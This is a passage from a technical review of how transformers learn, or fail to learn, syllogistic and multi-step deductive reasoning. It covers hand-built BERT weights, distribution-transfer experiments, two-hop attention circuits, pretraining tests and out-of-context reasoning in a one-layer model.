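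The MLP layer adds up the three returned values to get s and computes the new truth bit of the conclusion:

> 10 × [ReLU(s − 2.3) − ReLU(s − 2.4)]

If s is 2.4 or more, the two ReLUs differ by 0.1 and the result is 1. If s is 2.3 or less, both ReLUs are zero and so is the result. Three true conditions give an s of at least 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, but if one condition is not true, s is at most 1 + 1 + 0.2 = 2.2, so the formula works as a threshold gate with three inputs. The second ReLU caps the output at exactly 1, which keeps small errors in attention from building up from layer to layer.

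### The syllogism in three layers

After parsing, the network holds four vectors:

| Source | Vector | Truth bit of conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the fact | true, true, true → A | 1 |
| the rule | A, true, true → B | 0 |
| the word A in the rule | false → A | 0 |
| the query | B → B | 0 |

In the second layer, the rule's first head compares A with the four conclusions. The fact scores 1.25β, the placeholder β, and the two mentions of B less than 0.5β, so the head copies a 1 from the fact. With the two padding conditions, s is about 3, and 10 × (0.7 − 0.6) = 1, so B is now true. In the third layer, the query's vector matches B in the rule's conclusion in the same way, and the network outputs "true".

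If we change the fact from A to another adjective, D, whose signature has a dot product of 0.49 with A's, the conclusion D scores 0.74β. This is less than the placeholder's β, so the head copies a 0. Then s is about 2, B stays at 0 and the answer is "false". The rule about B is still there, so the conclusion depends on the middle term, as it should.

The same weights work for any two of the 150 adjectives, because only the signatures differ. Longer chains need more layers. Zhang and colleagues prove that a BERT with n layers can solve every problem of up to n − 2 steps, since one layer parses the text and another passes the result to the query. They also built the network with BERT's usual 12 layers, and it solved every problem of up to 10 steps. All the layers except the parsing layer have the same weights.

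### Training on two samples of the same problems

To train BERT, Zhang and colleagues first had to decide how to sample problems. Choosing uniformly from all possible problems would be useless, because over 99.99% of them have 30 adjectives and 120 rules. They used two other methods, which both give every problem some chance of appearing:

Rule-priority (RP) sampling first sets the number of adjectives, facts and rules, then generates the facts and rules at random and computes the answer.

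Label-priority (LP) sampling chooses the answers first, by labeling each adjective true or false. It arranges the adjectives in layers and gives each one above the first layer a rule whose conditions come from the layer below and have the same label as that adjective. Finally, it adds random rules that don't contradict the labels.

They generated 80,000 problems for each depth from 0 to 6, or 560,000 per method, and trained a separate BERT on each set. A third BERT trained on a mixture. To test it, they altered LP so that queries tend to have more alternative proofs, and called the result LP*. These are the accuracies in percent, with the training data before each arrow and the test data after it:

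| Depth | RP → RP | RP → LP | LP → LP | LP → RP | both → both | both → LP* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 99.9 | 98.1 |
| 1 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 66.9 | 99.9 | 97.2 |
| 2 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.9 | 53.0 | 99.8 | 92.5 |
| 3 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 99.9 | 54.2 | 99.4 | 80.3 |
| 4 | 98.3 | 90.4 | 99.7 | 59.5 | 98.8 | 65.8 |
| 5 | 97.5 | 75.0 | 99.7 | 65.6 | 98.1 | 55.6 |
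| 6 | 95.5 | 57.3 | 99.0 | 69.2 | 95.6 | 55.2 |

Each model did well on new problems from its own distribution and badly on some problems from another. The model trained on RP got only 57.3% of LP problems right at depth 6, not much better than guessing. The model trained on LP got only 66.9% of RP problems right at depth 1, the depth of the syllogism. Training on both distributions fixed both failures, but accuracy on LP* still fell to 55.2%.

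The 66.9% is the model's accuracy on problems of depth 1, which can contain dozens of irrelevant rules, rules with three conditions, and queries that don't follow. Zhang and colleagues do not report results for the bare syllogism separately.

### Counting rules instead of applying them

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to statistical features, such as the number of rules. In the RP data, 49.9% of queries are true in problems with 38 rules, compared with 92.7% in problems with 80. A model could therefore do better than guessing by answering "true" whenever a problem has more than 40 rules, without using the rules' content.

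This pattern arises because adding a rule to a problem can make new conclusions follow but cannot invalidate existing ones. It also appears in LP and in uniformly sampled problems, but the curve has a different shape in each. A network that has learned the curve for one distribution will misclassify problems from another.

One less obvious feature is the average number of adjectives per statement, counting a fact as one adjective. For the bare syllogism, the average is (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5. If the rule had three conditions, it would be (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. Rules with more conditions apply less often, so queries are less likely to be true when this average is high.

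To test whether BERT relied on the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues built a balanced version of RP, in which half of the queries are true at every number of rules up to 80. They generated ten times as many problems as they needed and discarded the surplus while keeping the size of the dataset and the spread of rule counts the same. A BERT trained on the balanced data scored 68.1% on LP at depth 6, up from 57.3%. The original RP model's score fell from 95.5% to 88.3% when it was tested on balanced problems of depth 6.

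This drop doesn't have to come from reliance on the number of rules, though they write that nothing else can explain it. Balancing also changes how hard the test is. Suppose a network never counts rules but finds false matches when there are many of them, so that it wrongly answers "true" to 30% of the false queries in problems with 80 rules and makes no other mistakes. On the original data, where 92.7% of the queries in such problems are true, it scores 97.8% on them. On balanced data it scores 85%. The improvement on LP has a similar alternative explanation, since the balanced training data contain more of the difficult false queries. The experiment shows that the make-up of the training data affects transfer, but it doesn't separate the effect of counting rules from these other effects.

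Balancing several features at once quickly increases the number of problems needed. If a share p of the queries in some group is true, balancing that group takes 1/(2(1 − p)) times as many problems. Among RP problems with 15 facts, 90.8% of the queries are true, so the factor is about 5.5. Fixing the average number of adjectives per statement as well (between 2.65 and 2.75) raises it to 20, and fixing the number of rules at 58 raises it to 55.6. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody could remove all such features from training data, because there are too many and some are too complicated to identify.

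### What failed transfer rules out

The correct answer to a problem doesn't depend on how the problem was sampled, so a network that computed the right answer to every SimpleLogic problem would score 100% on RP, LP and LP*. The trained BERTs don't, so they don't compute the right answer to every problem. Zhang and colleagues go further and conclude that BERT has learned statistical features instead of the reasoning function. That doesn't follow, because a network can contain most of the algorithm and still fail to transfer.

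For example, suppose β in the hand-set network is reduced from 691 to 100. A true mention of A then gets e^(100/32), or about 22.8, times as much attention as a mention that isn't established. If seven placeholders for A compete with one true mention, the head returns 22.8/(22.8 + 7), or about 0.76, instead of 1. A rule whose three conditions are all affected this way gets s ≈ 2.29, which is just too low to fire. This would happen often in the largest problems, where there are 30 adjectives and 120 rules with two conditions on average, so each adjective occurs as a condition about eight times. It would be rare in small problems. The syllogism's rule would still fire with seven placeholders, because its two padding conditions contribute 2 and bring s to about 2.76.

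This network would pass tests on small problems and fail on large ones, although it has every part of the algorithm and needs only a larger constant. Problem size can't fully explain the trained BERTs' failures, because problems in both RP and LP have 5 to 30 adjectives. But the example shows that a network can have the right mechanism and still fail on a new distribution.

A limit on depth could produce the same kind of failure. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, found a feature in RP data that would hide such a limit. When false queries are balanced by backward search, as in Zhang and colleagues' data, most come from problems in which forward chaining stops producing new conclusions after a few rounds, whereas a true query of depth 6 comes from a problem in which it keeps producing them for at least six rounds.

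A network could perform four correct rounds and then answer "true" if new conclusions were still appearing. It would be right about most RP problems at every depth. In LP problems, chains of true adjectives can run through many layers whether or not the query is true, so the network would answer "true" to many false queries, but only when the chains are long. This fits the results for BERT trained on RP and tested on LP, where accuracy stays above 90% up to depth 4 and then collapses. Nobody has shown that BERT works this way, but a partial algorithm with a statistical fallback explains these numbers at least as well as statistics alone.

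A depth limit doesn't explain how the model trained on LP performed on RP. A network with a depth limit should do best on shallow problems, but this one did worst at depth 2 (53.0%) and better at depth 6 (69.2%). It seems to lack a general way of applying even one rule.

For the syllogism, the RP model's failed transfer is no evidence against its having a general one-step procedure, because it scored 99.8% at depth 1 on both distributions. That score doesn't prove the model has one either, since the mixed model passed on both RP and LP but failed the next test. The LP model clearly has no such procedure, although it has the same architecture and amount of training data as the RP model.

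### Writing out the steps

György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, use the BERT results to argue for exact learning, which aims at the right answer for every input, instead of statistical learning, which aims at a low average error on some distribution. They show that a model can reach a low average error long before it gets every input right, even if the training distribution covers every input.

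Their example is comparing two m-digit binary numbers. The rules "the left number is larger" and "the left number is at least as large" differ only when the numbers are equal, which has a probability of 2^(−m) if the digits are random. For m = 20, that is about one pair in a million. According to their theorem, any learning method given fewer than 2^19 = 524,288 random examples then has at least a 25% chance of failing to identify one of the two rules. That is nearly as many examples as Zhang and colleagues had in each dataset. A network that makes rare mistakes in logic problems could be just as hard to distinguish from an exact one.

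Training can still succeed despite the theorem. A method with a built-in preference for the right rule can succeed with far fewer examples, and György and colleagues think exact learning is possible. But starting from the right weights doesn't guarantee that the solution will remain exact after training. They cite a result that Guy Van den Broeck, one of Zhang's co-authors, presented in 2023. He took a transformer whose weights solved a logic problem exactly and trained it further on instances of that problem, which can destroy the exact solution. György and colleagues attribute this to the loss function, because the weights that minimise it may not be the exact ones.

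György and colleagues repeated the transfer test from RP to LP with a new transformer of ten layers. One version had to answer immediately, while the other learned to write out forward chaining before answering. On the syllogism, the second version would write the fact A, the rule "if A then B", the new fact B, and then "yes". It got every RP test problem right and 99.9% of the LP problems, a large improvement over answering immediately. Their problems were smaller than Zhang and colleagues', with at most 20 adjectives and 40 rules, so the gain over BERT's 57.3% partly reflects an easier test. The test set had 2,048 problems, so even a perfect score would be compatible with an error rate of about one in a thousand.

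When the network writes out its steps, it only has to find one rule at a time whose conditions hold and write down the conclusion, which it can then read back as a fact. It doesn't have to chain six rules inside its layers. Each step with a one-condition rule is a syllogism about Alice. The success on LP is therefore good evidence that training can produce a one-step procedure that works on both distributions, but it provides little evidence about chaining inside the network.

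### Getting transfer without written steps

Vompa and Tammet tried to improve the immediate answers. They trained small transformers on RP problems with up to 30 adjectives and tested them on LP. They defined depth as the number of forward rounds needed to reach the query or run out of conclusions, which differs from Zhang and colleagues' definition. They balanced the training data by this depth to remove the clue that would otherwise hide a depth limit.

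They made three changes to training and then added layers. The first change lets every token in the problem attend to every other token, whereas tokens in an ordinary language model can't attend to later ones. BERT already does this, so it can't be what BERT lacked. The second trains the network on written steps alongside immediate answers. The written steps aren't available to the network when it answers immediately, but the same weights have to handle both tasks.

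The third change pairs each problem with a near copy that has the opposite answer. To make a false query true, for instance, the program adds a rule that completes a proof and deletes another rule with the same conclusion, so the number of rules stays the same. Balancing by discarding requires waiting for rare problems to turn up, and editing problems avoids that wait. In the RP data, the correlation between the number of rules and the answer fell from 0.28 to 0.02. The strongest clue measured was the number of rules that conclude the query. Its correlation with the answer fell from 0.49 to 0.13, so it still carried some information about the answer.

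These are the accuracies of immediate answers on LP, in percent. The training data contained no problems deeper than 6:

| Network | Depth 0–6 | Depth 7–12 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 layers, no changes | 56.8 | 48.2 |
| with attention in both directions | 56.8 | 49.3 |
| with written steps in training | 66.3 | 48.5 |
| with both | 81.0 | 55.4 |
| with both and paired problems | 85.7 | 62.7 |
| the same, 16 layers | 96.6 | 60.3 |
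| the same, 24 layers | 99.3 | 70.0 |
| the same, 48 layers | 99.9 | 76.2 |
| the same, 128 layers | 100.0 | 93.2 |

On average across the combinations tested, written steps added 18.9 points at depths 0 to 6, and attention in both directions added 8.4. Paired problems added 7.1 points if the training also included written steps, and nothing otherwise. With equal amounts of training data, the pairs added an average of 8.2 points over three runs, but their effect is uncertain because it varied a lot between runs.

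Extra layers helped only when combined with written steps. Without written steps, a network with the other two changes scored 65.6% with 8 layers and 61.6% with 32. Adding attention heads instead of layers raised accuracy to at most 93%. Further training with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, did not improve transfer.

One result supports Zhang and colleagues' suspicion about statistical features. The unmodified 8-layer network got 87.9% on new RP problems, but only 55.7% when Vompa and Tammet added just the paired problems to its training data. The network learned almost nothing once the pairs weakened the easy clues, which suggests that most of its earlier success came from those clues. However, Vompa and Tammet also report that the pairs make training harder in general, so the drop may overstate how much the network had relied on clues.

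Large pretrained models show a similar gap between immediate answers and written steps. Vompa and Tammet gave LP problems to open-weight language models with about 30 billion parameters, without training them on the task. From depth 2 onwards, the models' immediate answers were no better than guessing. One of them, Qwen 3, stayed above 90% when it wrote out its reasoning.

### Does the trained network resemble the hand-set one?

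The hand-set BERT uses the same weights in every reasoning layer. Vompa and Tammet tested a similar design that runs a single layer eight times. With MLP layers included, it scored 95.9% on LP at depths 0 to 6, compared with 89.1% for eight separate layers (both averaged over three runs). Forcing the network to reuse one step seems to make a transferable procedure easier to learn.

In other respects the trained networks look different. The hand-set network checks a rule's three conditions in its MLP layer, but the networks in the table, including the one that reached 100.0%, have no MLP layers, so they must combine the conditions using attention and the normalisation between layers. They also need far more layers. The hand-set design can solve every problem of depth 6 with eight layers, while the trained networks needed 48 before their immediate answers on LP stayed within one percentage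 point of their written reasoning at every depth up to 6. Vompa and Tammet say they can't fully explain this.

They did look for traces of the algorithm inside the networks. Forward chaining establishes one conclusion after another, so a problem of depth 6 takes six rounds. A network could instead merge rules, turning "if A, then B" and "if B, then D" into "if A, then D". Each round of merging doubles the number of steps a rule covers, so three rounds are enough for depth 6. To see which method the networks use, they rotated each layer's activations to line up with the last layer's and read off the answer the network would give at that layer.

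In an 8-layer network, the answer to problems with one-condition rules settled after about as many layers as merging would need. With three-condition rules, it settled after about as many as forward chaining would need. The network may use a mixture of both methods, but this evidence is only correlational, because reading an answer from a layer doesn't show how the network computed it. For the syllogism, the two methods are the same because there is only one rule to apply.

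The 100.0% accuracy at depths 0 to 6 was measured on 7,000 problems, 500 for each depth and answer, so after rounding it allows at most three errors. Beyond the training depths, the same network's accuracy fell to 93.2%, although 128 layers would be more than enough for twelve rounds of forward chaining. The network has learned something that agrees with the rule almost perfectly up to depth 6 and less well after that.

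## A three-layer transformer trained on premises in the prompt

In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with three layers and one attention head per layer to complete arguments of the form "Socrates is human, all humans are mortal, therefore Socrates is mortal," with both premises in the prompt. No rule in these problems has more than one condition, and no chain is longer than two premises. The network is small enough to follow the inference from layer to layer.

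They were looking for the cause of a failure in Llama 2 7B, an open-weight language model from 2023. When they added an irrelevant pair of premises to a prompt, the probability of the right conclusion fell by about half, as if the model were picking at random between the two possible conclusions.

### Five chains and a query

The training prompts contain only terms. "Mibo torvel" stands for "Mibo is a torvel", and "torvel drens" for "all torvels have drens". Each prompt has five of these two-premise chains, with no terms in common, and ends with one of the five members. The network has to output that member's property, so the other four chains are distractors. Within a chain, the membership premise always comes before the rule premise, but the chains come in random order and can interleave. Guo and colleagues draw the terms from a vocabulary of 30 tokens and reshuffle them for every prompt.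 A token that names a member in one prompt may name a property in the next, so the weights can't store any of the premises.

This format leaves out two parts of the syllogism. It does not mark the first premise as membership or the second as a general rule, so a network trained this way would treat "dogs are a species" like any other link. Every query also has an answer, so the network never has to withhold a conclusion.

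Training used 512 new prompts per step. Over the first 400 steps or so, the network slowly learned to divide its probability about equally among the five properties. Its accuracy jumped around step 800 and soon reached almost 100%.

An untrained network that gives all 30 tokens the same probability has a loss of ln 30, or about 3.40. Guessing among the five properties lowers the loss to ln 5, or about 1.61. The network can therefore achieve more than half of the possible reduction in loss without connecting any premises.

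### How the network guesses

Even a model that only guesses must work out which tokens are properties, because any token can be one. Categories and properties both occur as the second word of a premise, but categories also occur as the first word of a rule premise, so a token that occurs second and never first must be a property.

At step 400 the network finds these tokens by subtraction. In the second layer, each second word attends equally to all the first words before it. In the third layer, the query attends equally to all the second words and sums their outputs. Each second word raises its own logit and lowers the logits of the first words it attended to. "Torvel" therefore gets a positive contribution from "Mibo torvel" and negative ones from "drens" and the second words after it, while "drens" gets only a positive contribution.

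Guo and colleagues measured these contributions with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to an internal vector to show which tokens the vector makes more likely. At step 400, a property raised its own logit by 7.14 and lowered the logits of earlier categories by 1.55 on average. It lowered those of later categories by only 0.02, so the suppression depends on the prompt and not on fixed associations between tokens.

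The cancellation probably isn't exact. If a category raises its own logit about as much as a property does, about five later second words are needed to bring that logit back to zero, and a category whose rule premise comes last has only one.

### Following the middle term

After the jump, the network uses a different procedure, which Guo and colleagues call the sequential query mechanism. Here is a prompt with one distractor (the commas are only for readability):

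> Mibo torvel, Zeb glip, glip fangs, torvel drens, Mibo

In the first layer, each second word attends to the token just before it and copies that token. The head finds it by position, so it doesn't matter which word it is. The copy goes into a separate part of the residual stream, a buffer, where it doesn't overwrite the word itself:

| Word at this position | Word in its buffer |
| --- | --- |
| torvel | Mibo |
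| glip | Zeb |
| fangs | glip |
| drens | torvel |

In the second layer, the query "Mibo" attends to a position with "Mibo" in its buffer. The word at that position is "torvel", which the query copies into a second buffer of its own. In the third layer, the query attends to a position with "torvel" in its first buffer and copies the word there, "drens", to the output. The distractor fails both matches because its member isn't Mibo and its category isn't torvel.

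Guo and colleagues found that skipping all the MLP layers left accuracy nearly unchanged at every stage of training. They didn't ablate the attention heads, but each layer has only one, and no other component can move information between positions. If the query attends almost entirely to "torvel" in the second layer, the information it receives in that layer must come from that position.

The conclusion also depends on the middle term. If the rule premise were "plim drens", the last search would find no match, but the network would copy something anyway. The hand-set BERT had placeholders for this case, but Guo and colleagues' training data contain no prompts where the match is missing.

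A different mechanism would also get every prompt right. In the second layer, "drens" could use the "torvel" in its buffer to find the earlier "torvel" and copy "Mibo" from there. This would merge the two premises into "Mibo has drens", like the rule merging that Vompa and Tammet considered, and the query could then find "drens" directly by matching "Mibo". Merging saves layers on long chains, but for two steps both mechanisms need three layers. Both would give the same test accuracy, but their attention patterns differ. The second layer's important link starts at the query in the sequential mechanism and at the property in the merging mechanism. Guo and colleagues observed the sequential pattern and say that their results were consistent across random seeds.

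That consistency was not guaranteed. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) studies the same architecture on a task that needs an ordinary induction head, which any two of the three layers can form. Three circuits are therefore possible, and the initial weights influence which one training produces.

### Three parameters

To explain the jump, Guo and colleagues reduced the sequential mechanism to three numbers, α, β and γ, one for each layer. Let c, a and b be the vectors for C, A and B, each of length one and at right angles to the others. The model keeps track of four quantities:

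> buffer at A = w₁c
>
> buffer at B = w₁a
>
> second buffer at the query = w₂a
>
> output = w₃b

Each w is an attention weight between 0 and 1. If one position has a score of u and M others have a score of zero, the first position gets the weight

> S(u, M) = eᵘ / (eᵘ + M)

The three weights and the loss are then

> w₁ = S(α, N)
>
> w₂ = S(β w₁, 2N)
>
> w₃ = S(γ w₁ w₂, 2N)
>
> loss = −ln S(ξ w₃, V)

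The parameter α controls how strongly each second word attends to the word before it, while β and γ control how strongly the query responds to a match on the member and the category, respectively. In the second layer, the dot product of the query's vector c and a buffer containing w₁c is w₁. In the third, the dot product of w₂a and w₁a is w₁w₂. V is the vocabulary size, 30, and ξ, which Guo and colleagues also set to 30, is how much full attention to B raises B's logit. The prompt has 2N positions in this derivation, although the paper also uses N for the full length of 23. The first layer uses N because a token can only attend to earlier positions, which on average are half of the prompt.

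The prompt about Mibo has ten positions, including a start marker, so N is 5. Suppose α, β and γ are all 6:

> w₁ = e⁶ / (e⁶ + 5) = 403.4 / 408.4 ≈ 0.988
>
> w₂ = S(6 × 0.988, 10) ≈ 375 / 385 ≈ 0.974
>
> w₃ = S(6 × 0.988 × 0.974, 10) ≈ 321 / 331 ≈ 0.970

The logit of "drens" is 30 × 0.970, or about 29.1. The remaining attention of 0.03 is spread over the other positions, about 0.003 each, so "fangs" would get a logit of about 0.09. (The reduced model leaves out even this, because its output contains only b.)

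Other settings show how the layers depend on one another:

| α | β | γ | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.352 | 0.125 | 0.095 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.801 | 0.525 | 0.261 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 0.988 | 0.974 | 0.970 |
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 0.167 | 0.214 | 0.110 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 0.988 | 0.091 | 0.146 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0.988 | 0.974 | 0.091 |

Raising all three parameters from 0 to 1 barely changes w₃, the only weight that affects the loss. The third layer has almost nothing to match until the first two layers work, and improving the first two helps little until the third can use their output. Once all three parameters have grown somewhat, each makes the others more useful and the loss falls quickly. When Guo and colleagues trained the reduced model by gradient descent, its loss hardly moved for about 1,000 steps, then fell suddenly as all three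 parameters rose together.

### What the reduced model establishes

Guo and colleagues draw two causal conclusions from this simulation. The reduced model can't guess among properties, and its loss curve lacks the transformer's slow early improvement, so they attribute that stage to the guessing mechanism. The reduced model still has the jump, so they attribute that to the sequential mechanism.

The simulation shows that the sequential mechanism is enough to produce a sudden drop, but not that guessing delays the drop, because the reduced model also has a long wait. The two models' step counts aren't comparable, since they use different learning rates and training methods. The simulation also uses a separate model rather than intervening on the transformer. A more direct test would train the transformer while preventing second words from attending to earlier first words in the second layer,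 which would block guessing but leave the sequential mechanism intact.

As an account of the weights, the reduced model is incomplete. Let p₂ and p₃ be the position vectors of "Mibo" and "torvel" in the first premise. For this pair, α stands for

> p₃ᵀ Q₁ᵀ K₁ p₂

where Q₁ᵀK₁ is the first layer's query-key matrix. Guo and colleagues assume that this product is the same for every pair of neighbouring positions. They treat β and γ as the overall strengths of the query-key matrices in the other two layers and set all non-matching scores to zero.

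One could check all of this in the trained network. For β, one could compute the second layer's score for each of the 30 tokens as a query against each of the 30 tokens in a buffer. For each query, the matching token should score far higher than the other 29. Guo and colleagues instead compare the growth of the parameters with the growth of attention weights during training. Their reduced model therefore matches attention patterns and the shape of the learning curve, but they don't show that it matches individual weights.

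They do provide some evidence for the separate buffers. The vectors that the heads copy overlap with the tokens' embeddings less than random vectors would in the network's 256 dimensions. The assumption that the 30 token vectors are at right angles to each other is also at least possible, since 256 dimensions have plenty of room for them.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) connects a reduced model to a trained one more closely, though on a task that needs only one match. It tracks 19 parameters that summarise the network's weights and finds that three of them, which together form an induction head, grow large. When training could change only those three, the induction head still emerged, slightly faster than before. A similar experiment on the two-step task would show whether α, β and γ are enough for the real network to learn it.

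It is also unclear when the first layer starts copying the previous word. Guo and colleagues' main text describes it as copying in both stages of training, but their appendix describes its attention at step 400 as uniform over all earlier tokens. The network could guess with or without copying, because first and second words alternate and it can distinguish them by position. If the appendix is right, copying appears only with the later matches, as in the reduced model.

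### Completing and chaining rules

Maltoni and Ferrara, in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, trained an even smaller transformer on problems that include invalid inferences. A problem gives five rules between letters and asks whether another rule follows:

> D>E, A>B, F>G, C>A, E>F | C>B

This is a form of Barbara with three irrelevant rules. In other problems the chain can have up to five rules, or break before it reaches the conclusion. The network outputs the chain, here C>A and A>B, pads the unused places, and ends with 1 if the conclusion follows and 0 if it doesn't.

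Two layers with one head each and no MLP layers are enough. Because the network can read what it has already written, it needs only one match at a time, however long the chain is. The second layer's head has three jobs:

Rule completion comes after the network has written "C>". The first layer has copied C to the position of ">", and in each given rule it has copied the first letter to the position of the second. The second layer finds the A that has C stored with it and outputs A.

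The model chains rules at the comma after "C>A". The first layer copies A to the comma's position. The second layer matches this A to a given rule that starts with A, and outputs A again as the start of the next rule. The match has to exclude the A at the end of "C>A", which is possible because rules always start at the same positions.

For the final decision, the first layer copies B, the conclusion's second letter, to the end of the output. The second layer then checks whether B is the second letter of any rule in the written chain.

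Across 4,096 new problems, the head directed an average of 99.2% of its attention to the correct position when completing rules and 99.8% when chaining them. Maltoni and Ferrara also translated its queries, keys and values back into letters, using an approximate inverse of the weight matrices that keeps only their strongest directions. The expected letter almost always ranked first. These methods observe the network without changing it, but because each layer has only one head, the right letter could arrive by few other routes.

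### Evidence against a statistical explanation

The network learned the task from 3,072 examples and then solved nearly all of the 1,024 validation problems. It can't have memorised the answers, since there are about 469 billion possible invalid problems alone. It also couldn't have succeeded just by favouring "valid" or "invalid", because an answer counted as correct only if the whole written chain was correct.

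In an earlier version of the experiment, a small transformer learned such a shortcut for classifying problems without writing any steps. All the valid problems had chains of five rules, and each invalid problem contained one extra letter that broke the chain. Maltoni and Ferrara found no induction heads in the transformer, and further tests showed that it was counting the distinct letters.

They then changed the data so that valid chains could have any length from one to five, and invalid problems closely resembled valid ones. A larger, six-layer network that had to answer immediately memorised this training data and did little better than chance on new problems. The old clue partly remains in the revised data, because a valid chain of five rules has six letters while every invalid problem has seven. But the letter count identifies only the longest valid chains, and a network can't use it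 to work out which rule to write next.

The circuits didn't all form at once. In one training run, the network had learned to follow the rules and write every chain correctly by epoch 50, but its final 1 or 0, which indicates whether the conclusion follows, was right only 54.7% of the time. Guo and colleagues' task trains only the ability to follow the rules.

About 20% of the two-layer network's runs succeeded within 250 epochs, compared with 80% for a larger network. Maltoni and Ferrara analysed successful runs, so their account describes only what the network does when it learns the task.

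### Two steps after a trillion tokens

General pretraining is a much harder test of whether such circuits emerge. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports on 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, trained from scratch on one or two trillion tokens of filtered and partly rewritten web text. Some were transformers and others were linear models, which compress earlier text into a fixed-size memory instead of attending to all of it.

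The two-step test has seven short sentences. Three state people's birth years. Three more each state that a new person was born in the same year as one of the first three. In the last, the model has to give the birth year of one of these new people. The new person is C, the person born in the same year is A, and the year is B. Guessing among the three years gives 33.3% accuracy.

With no other text in the prompt, every model except the 8-billion-parameter transformers scored within five points of guessing, even at the best of two or three learning rates. Those transformers reached about 50%, the score expected from a model that followed the link a quarter of the time and guessed otherwise. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text removed most of their advantage.

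Every type of model trained on one trillion tokens scored at least 99.1% on single-step questions, in which five sentences stated five birth years and the model had to give one of them, with no background text. So the models could match a name and copy the year beside it, but they mostly couldn't use the result of one match to make a second.

Allen-Zhu also gave half of the models "Canon layers", which add information from the three preceding tokens to each token. These layers make the first step of Guo and colleagues' circuit easier, because a word no longer needs attention to get information from its neighbour. They didn't make the two-step inference reliable, but they help less here than they would with adjacent names, as in "Mibo torvel", because these sentences put several words between the two names.

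Allen-Zhu measured only outputs, so the scores don't show which part of the circuit was missing. Other wordings and attributes, such as cities instead of birth years, also gave results near guessing, so an unlucky choice of prompt is a less likely explanation.

### Why an easy circuit may not appear

The failure probably comes from the training data. It isn't due to a lack of capacity, because Guo and colleagues' network needs only three attention heads. By step 800, their network had seen about 410,000 prompts, and following the middle term would have lowered the loss on every one. Web text probably contains few passages in which the next word depends on combining two statements about unfamiliar names, because the conclusion is often already in the text or the model can predict it from general knowledge.

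Research on simpler circuits supports this explanation. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the formation of induction heads depends strongly on how often pairs of neighbouring tokens repeat and how reliably the second follows the first. Ordinary text has plenty of such repetition, so learning to make a single match improves prediction, but the extra match in a syllogism helps only where two separate statements share a term.

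Guessing among the birth years in the prompt also removes much of the incentive to learn to follow the link. Guessing uniformly among the 60 possible birth years gives a loss of ln 60, or about 4.09, while guessing uniformly among the three in the prompt gives ln 3, or about 1.10. Following the link can reduce the loss by only the remaining 1.10, and only in the rare passages that require it. Training on the rest of the data also changes the same heads for other purposes.

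Easier problems can help a network build the circuit gradually. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) found that networks trained on a retrieval task first formed an induction head and then added more heads one by one. Allen-Zhu's models had a starting point because they had mastered the single step, but they may have lacked enough two-step examples to make the next head useful. Allen-Zhu therefore recommends adding such examples early in pretraining, and reports that small transformers with Canon layers quickly learn a synthetic multi-step retrieval task when their training includes examples of it.

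Allen-Zhu also argues that skills missing after pretraining can be hard to add later, but Guo and colleagues' results suggest that this one isn't. They trained Llama 2 7B further on 1,000 prompts with one distractor each, after which it gave the right answer a high probability even with four distractors. They take this as evidence that the model had switched from guessing to the sequential mechanism, but they measured only its output probabilities, and merging the premises would also work with any number of distractors. The training and test prompts used the same few sentence patterns, so the result doesn't show that the model could follow a middle term in ordinary prose.

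## Premises learned into the weights

A prompt such as "Lassie has" contains no premises, so a network can complete it only from what training has put into its weights. The training data need not state the rule that dogs have lungs. They might include "Rex is a dog", "Rex has lungs" and "Lassie is a dog", but never "Lassie has lungs". These sentences state the membership premise for Lassie, but they support the rule only through the example of Rex.

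Researchers call the ability to fill such gaps out-of-context reasoning. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe a language model that learns during fine-tuning (further training on new data) that Raul lives in Paris, then answers that he speaks French. Here Raul is C, the people who live in Paris are A, and speaking French is B. They reproduced this behaviour in a network with a single attention head and explained it using the head's output-value matrix.

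### One matrix or two

The network has one layer and no MLP. Its prompt consists of a member, a relation and an end marker. One relation asks for the member's category ("Lassie is a") and the other for its property ("Lassie has"). If the head always attends equally to the member and the relation, the logit of each possible answer is a sum of two entries of the output-value matrix W:

> logit(answer) = W(answer, member) + W(answer, relation)

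The relation's column can raise all the properties above all the categories, but it is the same for every member. For the model to output lungs rather than gills for Lassie, W(lungs, Lassie) has to be larger than W(gills, Lassie), and no training example requires this.

Huang and colleagues trained two versions of this network. One has separate output and value matrices, as real transformers do, and W is their product, W_O W_V. The other trains W directly as a single matrix. Theorists often use the single matrix because it simplifies their proofs and can represent the same functions as the separate matrices if those are large enough.

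The training data had 80 members in 20 categories, and each category had its own property. It gave the category of every member, but the property of only one member in four. Both versions learned all of this perfectly. The version with two matrices also gave the right property for the other 60 members, and its weights for those conclusions had the same pattern as its weights for the conclusions it had been trained on. The version with one matrix failed on those 60 members because its weights for their properties were zero.

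### The missing entry

A matrix with two members and two answers shows where the difference comes from:

| W | Rex | Lassie |
| --- | --- | --- |
| dog | 1 | 1 |
| lungs | 1 | x |

Training sets three entries of W to 1 but doesn't constrain x. If we train W directly, x is a separate parameter that affects none of the trained answers, so gradient descent leaves it at its starting value near zero.

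Now suppose that W is a product and that each answer and each member has just one number, o or v. Then the other three entries determine x:

> x = o_lungs v_Lassie = (o_lungs v_Rex)(o_dog v_Lassie) / (o_dog v_Rex) = 1 × 1 / 1 = 1

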